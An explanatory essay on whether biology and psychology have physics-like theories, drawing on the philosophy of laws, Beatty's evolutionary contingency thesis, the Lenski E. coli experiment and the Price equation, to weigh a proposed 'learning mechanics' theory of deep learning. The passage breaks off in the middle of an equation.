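# Do biology and psychology have theories as physics does, and what does that suggest for a theory of deep learning?

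## What counts as a theory in physics, and how the question reached deep learning

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other recent AI systems. Engineers know how to build these networks and know that bigger ones trained on more data tend to do better, but nobody has a general account of why the training works so well or of what a given network will learn. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues predicted in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such an account is on its way. They call it "learning mechanics" and expect it to be the physics of deep learning.

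They compare it with two other ways of studying networks. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the internal features and circuits that produce a trained network's outputs, would correspond to biology. The study of a model's behavior, including its capabilities, personality and goals, would correspond to psychology.

LawrenceC soon reviewed the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. The review, *Quick Paper Review* (2026), repeated the comparison. In response to the comparison, a reader asked in the comments whether there will be a theory of biology and "a formal theory of psychology".

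Physics has theories that yield exact numbers from a few principles. If biology and psychology have theories of that kind too, the comparison is encouraging at all three levels. If they don't, much of what people want to know about neural networks may never have a theory in the physicist's sense, or may need a different kind of theory.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. The network takes in a picture or a stretch of text as a list of numbers. It multiplies these numbers, adds them up and passes them through simple nonlinear steps, layer after layer, to produce another list of numbers, which might represent the probabilities of the next word. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are, and which layers feed into which. People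 choose the architecture, and training sets the parameters, usually starting from random values.

Training needs data, meaning examples to learn from, and a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on those examples. It also needs a rule for changing the parameters. The usual rule is some version of gradient descent: work out which way the loss slopes at the current parameter values, then take a small step downhill. In symbols,

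new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient of the loss),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The smallest possible case is a "network" that multiplies its input by one parameter, w. The only training example has the input 2 and the right answer 6, and the loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so raising w will lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves w to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. A second step moves w to 2.92 and the loss falls to less than 0.03. The parameter is approaching 3, although nobody wrote that value into the program. In a real network, the same rule moves billions of parameters at once, over many steps.

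A network's designers write the architecture, the loss and the update rule, and they collect the data, but they do not write what the network learns. Simon and colleagues invite readers to try writing a function that tells dogs from cats using only pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because such functions are so hard to express. An engineer can read every parameter of a trained network and still not know how it recognizes a dog.

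Deep learning researchers know their equations of motion before an experiment starts and can record every weight and gradient as it runs, whereas physicists had to infer theirs from observation. Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle, because the ingredients interact nonlinearly across an enormous number of dimensions and no one has yet found a simple description of natural data such as images and text. The theory they have in mind would therefore omit most of the detail and describe aggregate quantities, much as a physicist describes a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each molecule.

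Each of the three levels looks for a different kind of finding. Suppose a network has learned to do arithmetic. Learning mechanics might give the rate at which its loss fell during training. An interpretability researcher would look for the circuit that carries the digit, and someone working at the level of psychology might test whether the model admits its mistakes. Simon and colleagues liken the scheme to the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm.

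They also draw a second comparison with biology. They hope learning mechanics could make sense of the mechanisms inside a network through the process that produced them, as evolution does for the parts of an organism. This suggests a different kind of future theory than a comparison with Newton does, and whether evolutionary biology has a theory in Newton's sense is disputed.

### Law, theory and model

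A pendulum illustrates Newton's sense of "theory". A weight, the bob, hangs from a string of length L. Someone pulls it aside and lets go. How long does one full swing take, there and back?

Newton's second law states that force equals mass times acceleration. Two forces act on the bob. The string pulls along its own length, so it cannot speed the bob up or slow it down along the arc. Gravity pulls straight down with a strength of mg, where m is the mass of the bob and g the acceleration of free fall. The part of that pull that lies along the arc is mg sin θ, where θ is the angle between the string and the vertical, and it always points back towards the lowest position. Newton's law then gives

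−mg sin θ = mL × (d²θ/dt²).

The mass appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ. Oregon State University's physics text reaches the same equation by way of torques. It is hard to solve as it stands. For small angles, though, sin θ is very nearly θ itself (in radians), and with that replacement the solution is a steady oscillation with the period

T = 2π√(L/g).

A pendulum on a one-metre string takes about 2.0 seconds to swing back and forth on Earth, whether the bob is lead or wood. A four-metre string doubles the time. On the Moon, where gravity is weaker, the one-metre pendulum would take about 4.9 seconds, which we can calculate without measuring it there.

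Newton's second law is a law, a general statement about how things move. Newtonian mechanics is the theory, which combines the laws of motion and gravitation with the mathematics for applying them to any arrangement of bodies. The simple pendulum is a model, a simplified version of the real object with all its mass at one point and a weightless string that doesn't stretch. The online textbook physics.info acknowledges that these assumptions are false and adds the small-angle approximation as another.

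False assumptions do little harm here because the same mathematics gives the size of the error. If the bob starts at 30 degrees, the true period is about 1.7 percent longer than the formula's. At 90 degrees it is 18 percent longer. The University of Central Florida's *Chapter 16 Oscillatory Motion and Waves* calculates g from a length and a period given to five digits each, and advises keeping the swing below about half a degree to match that precision.

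### Explanation as deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that all causal explanations in science deduce an event from general laws and the conditions at the time. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it climbs because the heat reaches the glass first, and the glass expands and makes more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than the glass does. The conditions here are a glass tube with mercury inside it and hot water around it. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, statements of these conditions and laws logically entail that the mercury will fall and then rise.

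Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, the premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, the premises must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". It applies to explanations of laws as well as events. For example, Galileo's law of free fall follows from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, given the Earth's mass and radius, so the g in the pendulum formula also has an explanation.

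On this account, explanation and prediction are the same argument made at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Mars, whose position at a later date can be deduced from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity. The deduction is a prediction if made before that date and an explanation if made afterwards. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. Saying that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at speed fails this test, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

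Hempel and Oppenheim applied the same pattern of explanation to psychology and economics. They observed that psychologists explain the behaviour of laboratory animals by laws of learning and conditioning, though often with less generality and precision than physicists manage. Their economic example was the fall in cotton prices in the fall of 1946, which was so sharp that exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended business. Newspapers traced it to one large speculator who began to sell and smaller ones who panicked. Hempel and Oppenheim thought this explanation relied on the law of supply and demand and on some regularities in how people protect their money. They called it incomplete because nobody could yet state these precisely.

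One objection to the account is that a deduction from laws can fail to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives a well-known example. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and that seems to explain the shadow. One can equally well deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but that doesn't explain why the pole is that high. Similarly, one can deduce the length of a pendulum's string from the time it takes to swing, but a string is not a metre long because it swings in two seconds. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that the account was missing causation.

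Michael Scriven argued that people explain things well without laws. For example, someone can explain that an inkwell tipped over because their knee hit the desk. Hempel answered that saying the knee "caused" this implicitly assumes a law connecting the two events. But most people who give or accept such explanations have no idea what that law would be.

### Laws and accidents

The whole account depends on the notion of a law, and a generalization can be true without being a law. Hempel's own example was a school board whose members all happened to be bald. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* has a better pair of examples: no gold sphere is a mile or more across, and no uranium sphere is either. Both generalizations are presumably true everywhere and always. But uranium has a critical mass, beyond which it sustains a nuclear chain reaction, so a mile-wide sphere of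 it could never hold together. Nothing similar prevents a gold sphere of that size from existing, and there just happens not to be one.

Philosophers say that laws, unlike accidental generalizations, support counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have been the case had things gone otherwise. If someone rich enough had set out to build a mile-wide gold sphere, there could have been one, whereas the same project in uranium would have failed. But accidental generalizations support some counterfactuals too. The encyclopedia article *Laws, Scientific* points out that every cube of gold would still have been smaller than a cubic mile if Jones had put on a different shirt this morning. The distinction must therefore depend on which changes laws remain true under, and it is hard to say which changes count without already knowing the laws.

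David Lewis defined laws by comparing all the true deductive systems that could organize the facts of the world, each made up of axioms and whatever follows from them. Systems with fewer axioms are simpler but tend to imply less. The laws, for Lewis, are the generalizations that belong to all the systems with the best balance of simplicity and strength, where strength is how much a system implies. The uranium sentence is probably a law on this account, since it follows from quantum theory and the nature of uranium. The gold sentence would need an axiom of its own and would add almost nothing. Critics object that simplicity looks like a matter of human taste. David Armstrong held instead that a law is a real relation of necessity between properties, so that being uranium necessitates being smaller than a mile across. Lewis objected that calling a relation "necessitation" does not show that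 it can necessitate anything. No account has won general acceptance.

### Four marks of a physical theory

The theory of the pendulum has the four marks of a physical theory, which are the features people tend to admire in physics. It has wide scope, since the laws that govern the bob also govern cannonballs and planets. Physicists can derive the period from a few principles. The formula predicts the period exactly, even for a pendulum on the Moon. Physicists also know the theory's limits of validity and can state them in degrees of swing.

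Simon and colleagues want much the same from learning mechanics. They say the theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means that it starts from a first-principles description of training, and "humble" that it has explicit boundaries. Their "comprehensive" theory would have a narrower scope than Newton's, covering the training process, internal representations and final weights of neural networks. They add that it should not try to describe everything about even these.

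Even in physics, some of these marks can appear without the others. Kepler gave accurate laws for the orbits of the planets in the early 1600s, but Newton derived them from deeper principles only late in the century. Simon and colleagues list several laws with a similar history, including Snell's, Boyle's, Hooke's and Ohm's. Derivation can also come without much prediction. The equations for a pendulum hung from the bob of another follow from Newton's laws, but the motion can be chaotic, so that a difference in the starting angles too small to measure grows until a long-range forecast is worthless. The second law of thermodynamics has enormous scope, from steam engines to stars, and rules out heat flowing by itself from cold to hot, but it doesn't give the rate of any process.

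Physicists often learn a theory's limits last. They used Newton's theory of gravitation with great success for two centuries without knowing where it would fail. Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than the theory allowed, and only Einstein's general relativity accounted for the difference. Sometimes it is easier to find a limit than to calculate what happens beyond it. An engineer can use a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the width of its pipe to calculate the Reynolds number, and from that single number predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, but computing the turbulent flow itself is extremely difficult.

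*What Makes a Mature Science*, a pseudonymous essay by Slime Mold Time Mold, judges a field by a different standard: whether it has found its entities, their properties and the rules by which they interact. Chemistry meets this standard, with 118 elements made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Biology meets it in part, since genes and the five nucleotide bases are promising entities but species and cell types have blurry boundaries. Psychology has barely begun. This standard puts the sciences in the familiar order, but a field could do well by it while making few exact predictions.

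Philosophers long assumed that a law of nature is a true, universal statement that supports counterfactuals, and they took Newton's second law as the model. They knew that biology and psychology had very few such laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), this troubled nobody as long as philosophers could regard it as a shortcoming of those sciences. Then biology in particular became too successful for that view, and philosophers had to consider that a science might produce real knowledge without laws like Newton's.

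## The view that biology has no laws of its own

The philosopher John Beatty (1995), in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis*, concluded that biology is a science of this kind. Organisms obey the laws of physics and chemistry, he held, but there are no further laws that belong to biology itself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every generalization about living things is either a piece of mathematics, physics or chemistry (or follows from these and some starting conditions), or it is distinctively biological.
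2. Every distinctively biological generalization describes an outcome of evolution.
3. Nothing in nature makes these outcomes necessary, so the generalizations are at best contingently true.
4. A law of nature has to be more than contingently true.
5. So no distinctively biological generalization is a law of nature.

Step 4 relies on the contrast between gold and uranium spheres, which Beatty uses too. He takes no position on whether the laws of physics might themselves be contingent in some deeper way. Most of his critics dispute what he counts as biological or what he counts as contingent.

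The Krebs cycle shows where he draws the line between chemistry and biology. It is a loop of eight chemical reactions that helps cells get energy from food using oxygen. As a matter of chemistry, the reactions will go ahead given the right enzymes and temperatures. But the biological claim that organisms that live on oxygen break down their carbohydrates through these reactions is true only of organisms with genes for the enzymes, and they have those genes because of how their ancestors evolved. Hans Krebs established the steps of the cycle early in his career and spent his later years trying to explain why it is so common. He argued that the alternatives yield less energy.

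### Two kinds of contingency

Beatty thinks outcomes of evolution are contingent in two senses. The weaker sense is that a trait spreads because it helps organisms survive and reproduce in a particular environment, and it may become rare again if the environment changes or new mutations appear. Humans have much less body hair than their closest relatives, perhaps because hair harboured ticks and lice or trapped too much heat, but the conditions that favoured bare skin may not last. The Krebs cycle already has exceptions, since some organisms use a short cut called the glyoxylate shunt, which skips the steps between isocitrate and succinate.

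The stronger sense is that evolution can end differently even from the same starting point and under the same selection. Mutations arise by chance, whether or not they would be useful, and there is often more than one good solution to a problem. Beatty's example comes from Darwin, who believed that all orchids descended from one species and faced the same problem of getting insects to carry their pollen to other plants. Different parts of the flower evolved to lure or trap insects in different species, and even the same part could do this in very different ways.

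This is why Beatty doubts that anyone could turn Bergmann's rule into a law. According to the rule, races of a warm-blooded species tend to be larger in cooler climates. The usual explanation is that a larger body has less surface for its volume and so loses heat more slowly. A cube with 10-centimetre sides has 0.6 square centimetres of surface for each cubic centimetre of volume, and a cube with 20-centimetre sides has 0.3. This geometry always holds, but the rule has many exceptions because animals can also keep warm by growing thicker fur or by burrowing. Someone who knew that the climate was cold and that selection favoured warmth still couldn't predict whether larger bodies, thicker fur or burrowing would evolve.

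Beatty grants that some outcomes are more contingent than others. The genetic code, by which cells translate genes into proteins, is nearly the same in all known life. Francis Crick called it a "frozen accident", because changing the code would alter so many proteins at once that the change could hardly be an improvement. Yet variants exist, for example in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release most of its energy. Brandon (1997), in *Does Biology Have Laws?*, adds that we would be foolhardy to expect life on Mars to share our code, unless we thought it shared an ancestor with us.

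### Mendel's law and the Hardy–Weinberg proportions

Mendel's first law looks like a better candidate, because much of the mathematics of evolution starts from it. Sexual organisms carry genes in pairs, and the two members of a pair may be different versions, or alleles. According to the law, half of an organism's gametes (its eggs or sperm) carry one member of the pair and half carry the other.

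Suppose a gene has two alleles, A and a, which make up fractions p and q of all the copies in a population, so that p + q = 1. Suppose also that the population is very large and mates at random, with no selection, mutation or migration. An offspring gets A from both parents with probability p × p, a from both with probability q × q, and one of each with probability 2pq, since the A can come from either parent. The proportions of AA, Aa and aa are therefore p², 2pq and q², which biologists call the Hardy–Weinberg proportions.

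When these offspring reproduce, all the gametes of the AA individuals carry A. By Mendel's law, so do half the gametes of the Aa individuals, or heterozygotes. The new frequency of A is

p² + ½ × 2pq = p(p + q) = p,

which is what it was before. If p is 0.6, for instance, 36 percent of the population is AA, 48 percent Aa and 16 percent aa, and the next generation's frequency is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6. Without some outside influence it will stay there for ever.

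Now suppose that heterozygotes pass on A 70 percent of the time. The new frequency is 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.696. A generation later it is 0.78, and after nine generations it is above 0.99, even though A does nothing to help the organisms that carry it.

Biased genes like this exist, and Beatty cites evidence of them in many species. The process that makes gametes also depends on genes, so fair segregation is itself a trait that evolved and could evolve away. Biologists are still trying to explain why it is so common. Graham Bell reported in 1982 that many of his colleagues found it easier to imagine circumstances favouring biased segregation than ones favouring fair segregation.

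Brandon calls the Hardy–Weinberg law a bit of fairly simple mathematics, because the frequency has to stay at 0.6 in any population that meets all the conditions, including fair segregation. The mathematics alone implies nothing about any actual organism. Read as a description of sexual organisms, the law is informative but sometimes false, because whether they meet the conditions depends on how they evolved. The pendulum formula is also algebra with conditions attached, but one of its premises is Newton's second law, which doesn't depend on the history of pendulums.

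### Moving the conditions into the law

Two other philosophers, Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky, had already objected that an exception need not make Mendel's law false. If the law has the form "if A, then B", an organism that doesn't meet condition A isn't a counterexample. Similarly, a parachutist isn't a counterexample to the law of free fall, because that law covers only bodies that fall under gravity alone.

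Beatty answered that biologists usually state the law for all sexual organisms, and some of these segregate their genes unfairly. The law's defenders therefore need a narrower condition. If they require whatever logically guarantees fair segregation, the law becomes a truth of logic. Specifying the circumstances in which selection favours fair segregation might not work either, because organisms might evolve some other solution that works equally well, as with Bergmann's rule.

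Another option is to specify the genes that produce fair segregation and the environment in which they do so. Waters, in *Causal regularities*, similarly separates regularities in how biological things behave from facts about how widespread those things are. Beatty accepts that there could be laws about how genes work, but he worries that a gene's effects depend on other genes, which also evolve. To rule out exceptions, such a law would have to trace the chemical reactions all the way from the DNA to the trait, and Beatty would class that law as chemistry.

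Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, took the objection further. If certain initial conditions caused fair segregation to evolve, there should be another generalization, that fair segregation follows whenever those conditions hold. Mendel's law is contingent on the conditions, but this second generalization may not be contingent on anything. Sober allows it to be probabilistic, which also helps with Beatty's stronger kind of contingency. If a cold climate can lead to either large bodies or thick fur, for example, the law could give the chance of each. But Sober describes only the form of such a law and doesn't specify the conditions or the chances.

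Sober and Beatty disagree less than this suggests. Both think evolution has no empirical laws. Beatty requires laws to be empirical, whereas Sober is willing to count a mathematical truth as a law if it describes how systems of some kind change over time and supports counterfactuals. Sober finds it odd that laws of evolution, when stated precisely, always seem to be mathematical truths, and he suspects that the way biologists build their models may explain this.

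Beatty also drew support from the way biologists argue. They often ask how widely a mechanism applies, not whether it is the correct one. For example, they debate how much of molecular evolution is due to selection and how much to chance. Newton, by contrast, advised assigning the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. Sober replied that physicists also ask how much each cause matters. Air resistance, for instance, greatly affects a falling feather but barely affects a bowling ball. He added that both sides of the molecular debate accept the equations. They disagree about whether the effective size of a population, multiplied by the advantage a gene confers, is much less than one.

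Brandon's contrast is harder to answer. Physicists can use an accurate measurement of Planck's constant anywhere, but biologists have to measure the strength of selection again for each new population and environment. Brandon still thinks their findings can explain things. If conditions in one field have favoured sexual reproduction in a plant for a hundred generations, that explains why most of its seeds there are sexual. It also supports the claim that a plant producing only asexual seeds would have done worse, but it doesn't justify a prediction about the next field.

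### Rosenberg's argument from complexity

Alexander Rosenberg argued in 1994 that biology has exactly one law, the principle of natural selection. His argument rests mainly on the complexity of living things rather than on contingency. As Sober presents it, an organism's physical properties fix its biological ones, but many different physical arrangements can produce the same biological property. For example, prey animals can escape their predators by running, hiding or tasting bad. Selection favours whatever works, regardless of its structure, so many physical structures come to do the same job. Rosenberg concluded that the living world is too complicated for us ever to find its laws, and that biology will remain a useful instrument for creatures with limited minds.

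Lange (2004) describes one of Rosenberg's later examples, the buckeye butterfly, whose wing spots predators mistake for the eyes of a bird of prey. Rosenberg holds that this is a historical fact about some organisms on this planet over a few million years, so it can't explain the spots without a law to back it up. He thinks the only biological laws available are the principles of natural selection.

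Sober objects that Rosenberg never explains how complicated is too complicated. Chemical properties also depend on physical ones, and Rosenberg accepts that chemists have found laws. Sober's best example is fitness, roughly an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce. Fit zebras, dandelions and bacteria have almost nothing physical in common, yet biologists have proved general results about fitness without listing all the ways of being fit. The example is a good answer to the claim that physical variety prevents general knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that biology has empirical laws, because the results about fitness are mathematical.

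### Virus shells and statistical laws

*Laws of biological design* tries to refute Beatty with a single counterexample. *Laws of biological design* (2010) takes it from the theory that Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug put forward for the protein shells of spherical viruses. Such a shell consists of 60T protein subunits, where

T = h² + hk + k²

and h and k are whole numbers, one of which may be zero. T can therefore be 1, 3, 4 or 7, but never 2, 5 or 6. A shell can have 60, 180, 240 or 420 proteins, but not 120, 300 or 360.

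Inference's *Mathematical Virology* explains the geometry. Hexagonal tiles, each standing for a cluster of six proteins, can cover a flat sheet but can't close up into a ball. A theorem of Euler's requires 12 of the tiles to be pentagons, each standing for a cluster of five. The shells in Caspar and Klug's theory have 12 pentagons and 10(T − 1) hexagons, so the number of proteins is 12 × 5 + 10(T − 1) × 6 = 60T. When T is 3, the shell has 180 proteins, arranged in 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons like the panels of a traditional football.

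This theory is the closest thing in the debate to the pendulum formula, because a short derivation gives exact numbers of proteins and the theory rules out many others. But *Mathematical Models for Tubular Structures* describes shells in the papilloma and polyoma family that have 360 proteins, a number the theory rules out. These shells have 72 clusters of proteins, positioned roughly as they would be in a shell with T = 7. Such a shell should have 420 proteins, with six in most clusters, but in these shells every cluster has five. A different tiling, made of kites and rhombs, describes them correctly.

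*Laws of biological design* argues that the rule can be a law even if the existence of spherical viruses is contingent. The exceptions make this hard to defend. Any shell with Caspar and Klug's arrangement, even a cardboard model, has 60T proteins as a matter of geometry, and Beatty's first step already allows for mathematical truths that apply to living things. The biological claim is that viruses build their shells this way, and the papilloma family doesn't. Still, a virologist who wants to know how many proteins to expect in a shell may not care whether the rule belongs to geometry or biology.

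Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, looks for laws in the theory of evolution and proposes two. The first is that heritable features have some chance of varying in any act of reproduction, without which no new species would arise. The second is that the chance of a major variation, one that affects the features by which we classify the species, in offspring that can still reproduce is far below one. Species would not last if this chance were high.

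Creath counts as a law any generalization that implies a non-accidental connection between events. By that definition biology has many laws, such as that a bull tends to poke back at anyone who pokes it. He agrees with Beatty that evolution would almost certainly turn out differently a second time, and thinks his own two statistical laws make this possible. Those laws apply very widely, but "more than zero" and "far below one" allow almost any number in between. Beatty could accept both laws and still hold that biology has nothing like Newton's. Mitchell, in *Pragmatic laws*, and the philosopher James Woodward instead treat generalizations as more or less stable, with no sharp line between laws and accidents.

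### Replaying evolution

Beatty's paper opens with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's comparison of evolution to a videotape that would end differently each time it was replayed. Biologists can't replay the history of life, but they can do something similar with bacteria, much as engineers can retrain a neural network from different random starting values. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from the same ancestor. Each day, his laboratory moves a little of each culture into fresh liquid. Every 500 generations, it freezes samples, which it can later thaw to restart evolution from that point.

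The liquid contains a small amount of glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, report that after about 31,500 generations, some cells in one population had begun to feed weakly on the citrate. By 33,000 generations, some of their descendants could use all of it, and these took over the population. None of the other eleven populations had acquired the trait after 30 years.

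The cells already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate in, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traces the change to a duplication that put a copy of this gene next to DNA that switches genes on in the presence of oxygen.

Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, considered two explanations for why the ability to use citrate took so long to evolve and evolved only once. It might need one extremely rare mutation, in which case it should be about equally likely to appear at any time. Or it might depend on earlier mutations in that population, in which case later cells should be more likely to acquire it. Blount thawed cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4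 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, though still rarely. Blount concluded that the trait depended on the population's particular history.

Leon and colleagues then asked what the earlier mutations had contributed. They inserted an active copy of the citrate gene into bacteria from different generations and had them compete with otherwise identical bacteria that lacked it. The gene improved fitness by about 2 percent in the cells that first used citrate. In the original ancestor the advantage was 1 percent, near the limit of what such tests can detect, so early cells might already have gained slightly from it. The gene was harmful in 11 of 23 other samples, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 percent. They think early citrate users would have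 lost out to competitors with more useful mutations. The trait could take hold only in a lineage where it was not harmful, once the population was adapting more slowly.

Other biologists got the trait much faster. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew *E. coli* with citrate and little or no other food. They either left the bacteria in the same flask or moved them to fresh liquid once a week, and obtained 46 independent citrate users. The first mutations took as few as 12 generations and the full trait no more than 100. The four mutants whose genomes they sequenced had the same class of changes as Lenski's. Most of the 46 came from a different strain, K-12, but Lenski's ancestral strain also acquired the trait within 63 days in a liquid equivalent to his. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the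 trait was rare in Lenski's flasks because of the experimental conditions.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, attribute the slow evolution of citrate use to the daily transfers and the choice of strain. When bacteria stay in the same flask for a week, citrate remains long after the glucose has run out, so cells with extra copies of the citrate gene have time to multiply. Lenski's strain also needed another mutation because it lacks a working version of the sensor that K-12 uses to recover succinate, which cells expel as they take in citrate. They estimate the chance of getting both necessary mutations at about one in 10¹⁴, and roughly 10¹⁴ cells had been produced by generation 33,000. They infer that the trait needed only time, and that all twelve populations would probably have acquired it quickly if Lenski had started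 with K-12.

Their estimate doesn't explain why Blount's later samples acquired the trait more often than the early ones. If the choice of strain made the difference, the outcome depended on a deletion of five DNA letters that the ancestor happened to carry. That would also be contingency, but of Beatty's weaker kind, in which different conditions give different results. Lenski's twelve populations are evidence for the stronger kind, because they began alike and were kept under the same conditions but differed in whether they could eat citrate.

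In most other respects, as Van Hofwegen and colleagues point out, the twelve populations followed surprisingly similar genetic paths. Similar outcomes also occur outside the laboratory. *Evolution*, a 2010 paper that defends the predictability of evolution, cites the rotating motors that bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms, evolved independently for swimming. Before their own experiments, Van Hofwegen and colleagues correctly predicted that citrate users would appear quickly and by the same genetic route as Lenski's. They based this on what they knew about the genes of *E. coli* and on a 1982 experiment in which the trait had appeared within two weeks, without needing a law of evolution.

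## The view that evolution has a general mathematical theory

Biology's best candidate for a theory like Newton's is the theory of natural selection. Beatty's claim that nothing had to evolve as it did is compatible with the view that the same mathematics describes every population in which some members leave more descendants than others. George Price published an equation for this in 1970 and later extended it to evolutionary change of any kind.

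### The Price equation

Suppose a population contains several types of parent. Type i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the parents and has the trait value zᵢ, such as a height in centimetres. A fraction qᵢ′ of the offspring descend from type i, and their average trait value is zᵢ + Δzᵢ. The type's relative fitness is wᵢ = qᵢ′/qᵢ, so a type whose share grows has a fitness above 1. The average fitness of the parents is 1, because the offspring's shares add up to 1.

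The average trait value changes by

Δz̄ = Σqᵢ′(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σqᵢzᵢ.

Since qᵢ′ is the same as qᵢwᵢ, this becomes

Δz̄ = (Σqᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σqᵢzᵢ) + ΣqᵢwᵢΔzᵢ.

The part in brackets is the average of w times z, minus the average of w (which is 1) times the average of z. That is the definition of the covariance of w and z. Writing E for an average over the parents gives the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

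In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the first term selection and the second transmission. The selection term is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The transmission term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, whatever its cause, weighted by how many offspring each parent has.

Here is an example with three types of plant:

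| | Short | Medium | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of parents (cm) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Share of parents | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Offspring per plant | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Relative fitness | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share of offspring | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Height of offspring (cm) | 10 | 20 | 26 |

The parents' average height is 20 cm. The average of fitness times height is 1.25 + 10 + 11.25 = 22.5, so selection adds 2.5 cm. The tall plants' offspring are 4 cm shorter than their parents, so transmission contributes 0.25 × 1.5 × (−4) = −1.5 cm. The equation gives a rise of 1 cm, which matches the offspring's average of 21 cm.

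Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line of fitness against the trait. In the example, the variance is 50 and the slope is 0.05 per centimetre, which again gives 2.5. Gardner points out that this expresses in symbols Darwin's argument that selection requires variation, and that the variation must be associated with differences in reproduction.

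### What an identity can do

The derivation uses only definitions and algebra, so the two terms would have added up to the right answer whatever numbers the table contained, and no observation could refute the equation. It also can't predict the next generation, because we can't calculate the fitnesses in it without already knowing how many offspring each type had.

Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compare the equation to the footballer's joke that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner accepts that the equation makes no predictions but thinks the joke supports his side, because a child learning football needs to know that. In his view the equation defines selection, which no model of a particular population could do.

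The definition has also helped to settle a decades-long dispute among biologists over whether altruism evolves because it helps relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes, or because it helps the altruist's group. Gardner credits the Price equation with largely resolving the dispute by showing that the two explanations divide the same covariance in different ways. The explanation based on relatives separates an individual's effect on its own fitness from its partners' effects on that fitness, and the explanation based on groups separates differences between groups from differences within them.

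Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that an equation's terms aren't necessarily meaningful just because the equation is always true. In one simulation, fitness rose with the square of a genetic score between 0 and 1, with no linear effect, but the usual form of the Price equation, which fits a straight line, gave a linear effect of 0.984. It still gave the correct total change, but the slope would have been different with a different mix of parents. There are many equations like Price's, one for each statistical model of fitness, and all of them are identities. Van Veelen would choose between them by checking which model fits the data, and counts it in a model's favor if its supposed constants stay constant as the population changes.

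Hamilton's rule is the best-known result about altruism. The biologist W. D. Hamilton held that altruism evolves when rb > c, where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely the two are related. Van Veelen shows that the rule describes selection correctly if costs and benefits add up, but needs more terms if, for example, two altruists together achieve more than the sum of what each achieves alone.

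Sober, who is willing to count mathematical truths as laws of evolution, gives Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection as an example. According to the theorem, a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation that offspring reliably inherit. In the plant example, if each plant passed on its relative fitness unchanged, the average would rise from 1 to 1.125, an increase equal to the variance of fitness among the parents, 0.125. Sober thinks this theorem governs populations just as Newton's laws govern particles.

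The comparison is partly fair, because Newton's second law also predicts nothing until someone supplies the forces. But physicists have a law of gravitation, which gives the gravitational force between any two bodies from their masses and the distance between them. Biologists have no general law that gives an organism's fitness from its structure and surroundings, and usually have to measure it.

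Recent work has made the mathematics more general still. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, a November 2025 paper, starts from the births, deaths and traits of individuals and recovers the Price equation from their sum. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the equation to the training of neural networks. Frank writes any update as

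change in parameters = Mf + b + ξ,

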